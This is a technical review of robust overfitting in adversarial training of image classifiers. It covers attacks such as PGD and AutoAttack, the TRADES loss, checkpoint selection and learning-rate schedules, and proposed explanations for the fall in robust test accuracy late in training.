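# Robust overfitting and checkpoint selection in comparisons of adversarial training methods

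## Adversarial training and how its results are measured

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on images that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to cause errors. The models saved during one training run can differ by many percentage points in accuracy under attack, and researchers do not all report the same one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network whose accuracy under attack fell from 56.8% shortly after the halfway point of training to 48.6% at the end. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, evaluate one saved model per run, which they choose using images kept out of training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, report results for both the most robust model of the run and the last one.

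### The images and the networks

The classifiers are neural networks that take an image and return a score for each class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship and frog. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version with 200 classes.

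Comparisons often use a ResNet-18 or a Wide ResNet. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. Its "pre-activation" variant reorders the operations inside each block. A Wide ResNet has the same kind of shortcuts but many more channels per layer, and its name gives its dimensions. WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times the basic width. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists it at 36 million parameters. The choice of network alone affects the results. Using the same training method and type of attack, Rice and colleagues measured 56.8% accuracy under attack for a Wide ResNet and 53.3% for a pre-activation ResNet-18, each at the most robust point of its run.

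### What an attack may change, and what training minimises

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. Researchers define "slightly" by fixing a set of allowed perturbations in advance. The most common choice is the l-infinity ball of radius ε, which allows every number in the image to change at once, each by at most ε.

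The usual l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attack may change every one by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. Some experiments instead limit the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which lets an attack change a few pixels by a large amount if it leaves the rest unchanged. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the l-infinity radius at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

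Adversarial training in its modern form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ a perturbation and S the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this highest loss as low as possible on average over the data.

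Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. Each training step attacks a small batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary training data. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an exact worst case gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since the loss has kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima, but in their experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

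### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed set and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each value in the image would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, as plus or minus one. The attack moves each value by the step size α in that direction, then clips any value that has left the allowed range back into it.

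If an attack has a radius of 8 levels and a step of 2, a grey pixel with value 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start adds 3 and the loss grows as the pixel brightens, the attack begins at 103, and the first two steps raise the pixel to 105 and then 107. The third step would raise it to 109, but clipping reduces this to 108, where the pixel stays as long as the gradient is positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the gradient negative, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. A second limit applies to a pixel with an original value of 252, because no value can exceed 255.

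PGD-10, or ten-step PGD, usually has a step size of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Ten steps can change a pixel value by up to 20/255, and the allowed interval is only 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point. The same attack can serve in both training and testing. PGD training, the usual baseline in this field, uses PGD as the inner attack and cross-entropy as the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a faster attack that takes a single step as large as the whole radius. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 3.5 times as long with PGD as with FGSM. Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training.

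### The TRADES loss

The rival that appears most often beside PGD training is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a split of the error under attack into two parts: errors on unaltered images, and correct predictions that an allowed perturbation can overturn. With f(x) for the network's class probabilities, CE for cross-entropy and δ̂ for the perturbation that PGD finds, the two losses for one image are:

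$$\text{PGD training:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\hat\delta),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

PGD training teaches the model to predict the correct label on attacked images only, whereas TRADES teaches it to predict the correct label on clean images and adds a penalty when its prediction on the attacked image differs. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and doesn't depend on the label. The inner attack in TRADES also maximizes this divergence. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the attack needs a little random noise to start.

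The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ and set it to 6 in their strongest CIFAR-10 model. When they raised it from 1 to 5 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.68% to 50.64%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.01% to 81.72%.

### Epochs, checkpoints and the division of the data

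An epoch is one pass through the training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them, so an epoch with batches of 128 takes about 390 weight updates. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and most schedules reduce it during training. Rice and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on unseen images peaks shortly after the first cut and then declines.

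A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. Saving once per epoch in a 200-epoch run gives 200 checkpoints. The final checkpoint, which many papers call "last", holds the weights at the end of the schedule. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy in the run, which is hard to interpret without knowing which images and which attack were used to measure it. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, when a chosen measure stops improving. Final results can also depend on a choice of epochs. Rice and colleagues, for example, average their end-of-training figures over the last five epochs.

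Researchers use the training set to fit the model's weights and the test set, which has 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, to estimate how the finished model performs on unseen images. The estimate is unbiased only if the test images did not influence any earlier decision, including which checkpoint to keep. Researchers can make such decisions with a validation set, taken from the training images before training begins. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. Pan and Yao did the same, and held out 2,000 images for Tiny-ImageNet.

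The number of images evaluated limits the precision of any comparison. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. The difference between two checkpoints from the same run usually has a smaller standard error than this when both are tested on the same images, because they get mostly the same images right and wrong.

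### Why robust accuracy always belongs to an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers instead measure the share of images on which a particular attack fails. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak, so every measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, can be measured directly. Some papers, including that of Rice and colleagues, report robust error, the share of images that the model gets wrong under attack. Results appear here as accuracies throughout, so the 43.2% error reported by Rice and colleagues is the 56.8% accuracy given above.

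Measured robustness can depend as much on the attack as on the training. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Adding more steps brings diminishing returns. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark scored 48.35% under PGD-10 and 46.31% under PGD-50. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a much worse case, in which a network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting scored 86% under three steps of PGD, but PGD-10 broke it.

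*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make results comparable. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model, and each attack addresses a way ordinary PGD can fail.

The first, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, adapts its step size instead of keeping it fixed. It begins with a step of twice the radius and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found.

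The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein therefore use a "difference of logits ratio". For scores z, correct class y and a wrong class t that the attack aims at, it is

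$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where the bracketed numbers rank the scores from the highest down. A constant factor cancels out of the fraction. The attack aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. For one published defence with this weakness, the first attack left 79.67% accuracy and the second 41.16%.

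The third, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the radius. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores. It uses no gradients, so it can work where they are misleading. On another defence, FAB broke no images, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

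An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so accuracy under the full set can be lower than under any single attack. Croce and colleagues describe running each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50% for the defence just mentioned and 44.33% for Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network, the latter two points below its accuracy under PGD-50.

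AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the leaderboard also lists a lower figure when another attack achieves one. AutoAttack is also slow. On a CIFAR-10 image that withstands every attack, it takes 1,900 gradient-based iterations and up to 5,000 further queries, whereas PGD-10 takes ten steps. Pan and Yao therefore choose a checkpoint by running PGD-10 on the validation images, and run AutoAttack only on the chosen model.

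## How robust test accuracy peaks and then falls

When a network trains on unaltered images, its accuracy on unseen images usually improves or holds steady as training continues. Rice and colleagues point out that the best checkpoint of such a run therefore tends to be one of the last. In adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaks and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. Rice and colleagues named this decline robust overfitting.

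### The CIFAR-10 run

The main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs and used PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255 as both the training and test attack.

Robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate is first cut, at epoch 100, and briefly peaks at 56.8%. It then declines for the rest of training, despite a second cut at epoch 150, and ends at 48.6%, 8.2 points below the peak. By then, the model misclassifies about 820 more of the 10,000 test images under attack than it did at the peak.

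The decline in robust test accuracy does not show up in other quantities researchers usually track. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and the training loss keeps falling. Clean test accuracy rises only slightly, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end. Anyone who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would conclude the last checkpoint was the best.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, locate the peak more exactly. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule, and it was most robust at epoch 108, eight epochs after the first cut. It became less robust over the remaining 92 epochs, which were 46% of the training time. For this radius, they report robust test accuracy of 36.9% at epoch 10, 47.8% at the best checkpoint and 42.5% at the last. Their peak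 is lower than the 53.3% that Rice and colleagues measured for the same type of network, so only differences within each paper are comparable.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the individual test images behind the decline, using ResNet-18 models from PGD training and TRADES. Its "forgotten set" consists of the images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under 20-step PGD and the last checkpoint does not. Without any perturbation, the last checkpoint still gets more than 95% of them right. These images have lost margin, meaning that a smaller perturbation is now enough to change the prediction. Their high clean accuracy is partly expected, since an image classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint is probably an easy one. Because the last checkpoint misclassifies most of these images only under attack, robust accuracy can fall by several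 points while clean accuracy stays where it was.

### Other datasets and the l2 norm

Rice and colleagues ran PGD training on four datasets, with separate runs for l-infinity and l2 limits on the perturbation. For the table, they chose the best checkpoint using the test images, and the clean and robust accuracies come from the same checkpoints. The networks are pre-activation ResNet-18s, except for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity limit and ResNet-50s on ImageNet.

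| Data | Norm and radius | Robust, best (%) | Robust, final (%) | Fall (points) | Clean, best (%) | Clean, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | l2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
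| CIFAR-100 | l2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | l2, radius unclear | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

Robust accuracy falls in all eight runs. Some gap between the best and final figures would appear even without overfitting, because the best is a maximum over many noisy measurements and the final is an average. This effect is probably small on the first three datasets, where robust accuracy has a standard deviation of less than half a point over the last five epochs and most of the falls are more than ten times that. The l2 run on SVHN, with a fall of 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.27, is the least clear case.

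Robust accuracy falls less under l2 than under l-infinity on each of these three datasets. The norm itself may not be the cause. Peak robust accuracy is 13 to 15 points higher in the l2 runs, so the l2 attack at this radius is also easier to resist.

Robust test accuracy can peak before the first cut in the learning rate. This happens on SVHN, where training starts at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and in the l2 run the decline begins after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins only when the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs start below it.

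The paper states that clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 declines together with robust accuracy, but in its own figures this is true only of the l2 run. Under l-infinity, clean accuracy rises by 1.4 points.

### The ImageNet runs

The ImageNet falls are by far the largest in the table and the least reliable. Rice and colleagues took two robust models that other researchers had released and continued training them.

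The l2 model had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least 10 more at 0.01. Its robust accuracy changed little until Rice and colleagues cut the learning rate to 0.001 at epoch 150, and then it fell. They could not find the l-infinity model's training logs and knew only that it had trained for at least one epoch at 0.001. Further training raised this model's robust accuracy from 33.6% as released to 37.3% at the best checkpoint, and then the model gradually deteriorated without any further cut in the learning rate.

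The two ImageNet runs were so noisy from epoch to epoch that the published curves are averages over ten epochs. In the last five epochs of the l-infinity run, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points in one run and 23.1 in the other, so these networks became worse at classifying images in general. This did not happen on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet runs are good evidence that long training can harm a robust ImageNet model, but weak evidence of how much of the harm is robust overfitting.

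The l2 radius for ImageNet is also uncertain, because the paper contains three values. The tables list 76/255 (about 0.3), the main text has 128/255 (about 0.5), and the appendix describes an attack that takes seven steps of size 0.5 inside a ball of radius 3. With either of the first two values, a single step would cover the whole radius. Only a radius of 3 suits the step size, so the experiments probably used 3.

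The main text of the version that Rice and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020 has the same headline results as the preprint and the same conflict between 76/255 and 128/255. Both versions also have the same mistake in a table on regularization, where one method's final error is repeated in the column for the difference. Readers can use either version for the main-text results, but the details of the ImageNet runs, the learning-rate schedules and the clean accuracies come from the preprint's appendices.

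### How the learning-rate schedule moves the peak

Since the peak on CIFAR-10 comes so soon after a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might avoid the decline. Rice and colleagues tested this with a pre-activation ResNet-18 and five schedules:

- **Piecewise decay** is the standard schedule, with its two sudden cuts.
- **Multiple decay** lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 to 0.01, over 500 epochs.
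- **Linear decay** stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs, falls in a straight line to 0.01 over the next 50, and stays there for the last 50.
- **Cyclic** rises from zero to 0.2 over the first two fifths of training and then falls back to zero.
- **Cosine** follows a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs.

The smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting occurred with all of them. Each also had a lower peak than piecewise decay, because robust accuracy began to fall before it could get as high. With the cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end of training, which makes the final checkpoint look better relative to the best. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs lowered the robust accuracy of both checkpoints.

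Rice and colleagues then varied the piecewise learning rate schedule, one setting at a time. They left out the last 50 epochs, since most of the fall in robust accuracy comes soon after the first cut. The standard settings, with a cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, gave a peak robust accuracy of 53.3% under PGD-10. Moving the cut to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave peaks between 52.6% and 53.1%. Raising the starting rate lowered the peak further, to 51.3% at 0.3 and 49.0% at 0.5. Cutting the rate only to 0.05 gave a peak of 50.7%, while cutting it to 0.006 gave the highest peak, 54.0%. The paper describes this improvement as 0.5 points, though its table shows 0.7. Robust accuracy still fell after the peak in every run.

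The gain from tuning is barely larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images, and the figures come from single runs. The losses from bad settings are much larger. Peak robust accuracy ranges from 49.0% to 54.0% across the 13 combinations, so a badly chosen schedule can lower a baseline's robust accuracy by several points even when the researcher picks its best checkpoint.

A short enough training schedule can end at the peak, before robust accuracy falls. Rice and colleagues showed this for FGSM training. With piecewise decay over 200 epochs, robust accuracy was 46.3% at the best checkpoint and 40.2% at the final one. With a cyclic schedule over 50 epochs, it was 46.8% at the final checkpoint. The number of epochs has to be right, because a shorter run stops before the network is as robust as it could be and a longer one overfits. The final checkpoints of two methods may therefore differ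 in robust accuracy only because one schedule stopped closer to the peak.

### Network width and perturbation radius

Wider networks are more robust both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 at a range of widths on CIFAR-10. Doubling the width from 10, used in the main CIFAR-10 run, to 20, the largest their hardware could run, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and by 2.6 points to 51.2% at the end. The wider network still lost 7.0 points after its peak. At every width, robust accuracy on the training images was lower at the best checkpoint than at the final one.

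The final checkpoint of the width-20 network is 5.6 points less robust than the best checkpoint of the width-10 network. In this experiment, choosing the best checkpoint improved robustness more than doubling the network's width did, even though doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights.

The perturbation radius has a stronger influence on whether the decline appears. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was mild at 2/255 and became more severe as the radius grew. They reported no significant overfitting in ordinary training, without perturbation.

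The fall becomes smaller again at radii above 8/255. Wei and colleagues measured a drop from 47.8% to 42.5% at 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255. They take this as a sign that very large radii reduce robust overfitting. The drop does shrink from 5.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the peak is also much lower at the larger radii, and the loss is between 10% and 12% of the peak at all three. Their figures could equally mean that the networks had less robustness to lose.

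### Double descent

The finding that longer training makes a network worse seems to conflict with double descent, a well-known pattern in deep learning. In classical statistics, error on new data falls at first as models grow more complex, then rises once they start to fit chance patterns in the training data. With modern neural networks, the error often falls a second time as the model grows larger still, which is one justification for using very large networks. The same curve can appear as training time increases, since a network that trains for longer can also fit more complicated patterns.

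Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarial training too, but only as network width increased. The final checkpoint's robust test accuracy first rose with width, then fell, and rose again from a width of 5 onwards. At width 5, the network was still far from fitting all of the attacked training images, whereas in ordinary training the second improvement usually begins at about the point where the network fits its training data. During each training run, however, robust accuracy peaked and then declined, whatever the width. If longer training had the same effect as a larger network, the large networks should have improved with more epochs, but they got worse. Rice and colleagues therefore treat double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena.

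The double descent in width also depends on the network's activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied between its layers. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), double descent appeared as networks grew wider when they used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, but not when they used SiLU, a smooth alternative.

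Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time, which earlier researchers missed because they stopped training too soon. They ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate for far longer than usual. For a WRN-28-5, robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and for a small one it fell throughout.

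The two sets of experiments are compatible. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, in most cases with a falling learning rate, so they would not have seen a recovery that begins at epoch 1,000 with a fixed learning rate. Dong and colleagues' result weakens the claim that longer training always harms robustness, but it makes little difference to published comparisons, which usually rely on runs of 200 epochs or fewer. Calling the decline the first part of a double descent also does not explain why it happens. Dong and colleagues explain it with a separate argument about incorrect labels.

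### Robust and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Despite the similar name, this is a different failure from robust overfitting, not a severe form of it.

Pan recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. In one run, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving a checkpoint every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In three runs with different random seeds, it happened between epochs 19 and 21, long before robust overfitting usually starts on CIFAR-10.

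During the collapse, the training attack stops working. Pan compared the direction in which FGSM changes an image with the direction that PGD finds, using a measure that is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 over 100 batches. From then on the network in effect trains on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval. The training loss barely changes. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77%.

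Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. If PGD breaks training images that FGSM cannot, the network has adapted to a weak attack. This check does not detect robust overfitting, because the network keeps getting better at resisting the full PGD attack on its training images and loses robustness only on images it has not trained on.

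Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues used FGSM with a step of 10/255 and the long piecewise schedule, catastrophic overfitting occurred. Reducing the step to 7/255 stopped this, but robust accuracy in those runs still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Current optimizers and networks

Most of these results come from convolutional networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer in adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses similar settings and reports the same curve, with robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rising sharply after a learning rate cut at epoch 100 and then dropping.

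Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, tested whether the decline depends on the optimizer. They used SGD, AdamW and Muon. AdamW scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer popular for training large models, makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. The study also included two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate the patches.

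Each CIFAR-10 run lasted 100 epochs, with cuts to the learning rate after one third and two thirds of training. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on a small validation set and evaluated it on the full test set, so its test accuracy can be lower than the final checkpoint's. The table shows robust accuracy against an l-infinity attack of radius 8/255, first at the best checkpoint and then at the final one, for networks trained against that attack alone.

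| Network | SGD (%) | AdamW (%) | Muon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 45.81 → 41.73 | 39.64 → 38.63 | 43.86 → 43.68 |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.11 → 37.23 | 42.47 → 41.38 | 46.71 → 43.81 |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.12 → 39.17 | 42.59 → 40.91 | 46.58 → 46.76 |
| ViT-B | 30.97 → 26.15 | 12.12 → 12.93 | 30.36 → 19.93 |
| ViT-L | 34.26 → 25.61 | 12.85 → 6.13 | 31.79 → 23.03 |

With SGD, robust accuracy falls on all five networks. With Muon, it barely changes on the ResNet-18 and the WRN-34-20, but it falls by 2.9 points on the WRN-34-10 and by 10.4 and 8.8 points on the two transformers. With AdamW, it falls little on the convolutional networks, but its peak is lower on two of the three, and the transformers hardly train at all. Clean accuracy rises between the two checkpoints in every SGD and Muon run in the table, as it did in the original CIFAR-10 run.

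Which optimizer looks better also depends on the checkpoint. On the ResNet-18, SGD leads Muon by 1.95 points at the best checkpoint but trails it by 1.95 points at the final one.

These figures appear to come from single runs. SGD also does worse on the WRN-34-20, with 193 million parameters, than on the ResNet-18, with 11 million, although Rice and colleagues found that larger networks do better, so the SGD settings may not suit the wide networks. It is also unclear which attack produced the numbers. Yan and colleagues name Auto-PGD as their default test attack, but elsewhere they list the three best-checkpoint figures for the WRN-34-10 as AutoAttack results.

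Their ImageNet experiment fills part of the gap left by Rice and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 models for 100 epochs against a mixture of l-infinity attacks and l1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes to an image. On 2,000 validation images, l-infinity accuracy fell from 22.2% to 8.4% with SGD and from 19.0% to 9.3% with Muon. Clean accuracy fell by 5 points with SGD but rose by 2.5 with Muon, so at least in the Muon run, the model lost robustness without getting worse overall.

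Some recent methods nearly prevent the decline. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists one, ReBAT, with 55.77% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best checkpoint and 56.03% at the final one. Changing the optimizer to Muon is not enough to prevent the decline, and Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping on a validation set. For networks that must resist several types of attack, they advise counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them, because accuracy can fall much more under one attack than under another. In one of their runs, a WRN-34-20 trained with Muon against both l-infinity and l1 attacks lost only 2 points of l-infinity accuracy between the best and the final checkpoint, while its l1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%.

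## Why robust test accuracy falls: the proposed explanations

Researchers agree that late in adversarial training, a network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to new images. They disagree about which training images cause robust test accuracy to fall, what the network learns from them, and why the decline starts when it does. Any explanation has to account for the fact that the decline is mild or absent at small perturbation radii, that clean accuracy stays almost unchanged, and that on CIFAR-10 the decline usually starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

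### Hard and ambiguous training images

Ordinary "one-hot" training labels give the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that these labels are too confident for some attacked images. A photograph that could pass for either a cat or a dog lies close to the boundary between the two classes, and an attack moves it closer. The network learns the clear cases first and can then lower its training loss further only by memorizing the ambiguous ones, which makes it less robust on new images.

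Their evidence is indirect. Robust accuracy did not decline when they trained with a small radius, where one-hot labels are more reasonable. They also trained two networks from different random seeds and used each to rank the training images by loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order, so difficulty depends mostly on the images and not on chance in one run. Neither result shows that fitting the hard images causes the decline.

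*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how the difficulty of the training images affects robust overfitting. Each CIFAR-10 image was scored by its average loss under attack over a whole training run. A ResNet-18 was then trained with PGD on class-balanced subsets of 10,000 images. Robust test accuracy declined with a random subset but not with the easiest images. With the hardest images, the network did little better than guessing on the test set, even after longer training or with a different optimizer. Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave useful clean accuracy, so they are harmful mainly when combined with a strong attack.

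Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the full training set. Early in training, the loss fell fastest on the easiest tenth of the images. Later, while robust test accuracy was declining, it fell fastest on the hard ones.

They also prove that fitting hard images tends to make a network's output more sensitive to its input. The theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. It gives a lower bound on this constant that rises with

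$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$$

where C is the training loss under attack, σ² measures how ambiguous the labels are, and h never decreases as the radius grows or as C falls. The bound therefore rises as training lowers the loss, and it is higher for ambiguous images and large radii. It applies only once C is low enough to make γ positive.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is infeasible for a ResNet-18, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit. At a radius of 2/255, this limit was 12 times higher for a network trained on the hardest images than for one trained on the easiest. At 8/255, it was 39 times higher. This pattern was expected, but an upper limit cannot confirm a lower bound, and a network with a high Lipschitz constant can be vulnerable but need not be.

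### Labels that no longer fit the perturbed image

Dong, Liu and Shang trace the problem to the way adversarial training assigns labels. A perturbed image keeps the label of the original, even if the perturbation has made a ship look slightly more like an aeroplane. If attacks on a group of near-identical ship images lower the true probability of "ship" from 100% to 90%, keeping the label "ship" for all of them is like mislabelling about 10% of the group.

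They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p, that this creates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p \ge a\,\varepsilon - b\,\varepsilon^2 - s, \qquad a = \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma_M}{4}, \quad s = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of images and q is the average probability that the assigned label is right before any attack. L limits how steeply the true class probability can change, and σ_m and σ_M are that probability's smallest and largest curvatures. The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the true class probabilities and takes a single gradient step. A second version replaces those probabilities with a trained network's predictions and adds error terms.

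For small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the data, which matches the mild decline at 2/255. If every image is unambiguous, q equals 1 and the bound does not guarantee any label noise. At large radii, the negative ε² term dominates and the bound stops being informative. Nobody knows the true class probabilities of photographs, so the noise the bound implies for CIFAR-10 can't be calculated.

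The best evidence is an experiment without adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on the altered images. At a radius of 16/255, test error fell and then rose. It did not rise when they trained on the original images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at a radius of 80/255. This suggests that perturbing the images causes overfitting only if the perturbation moves them towards another class.

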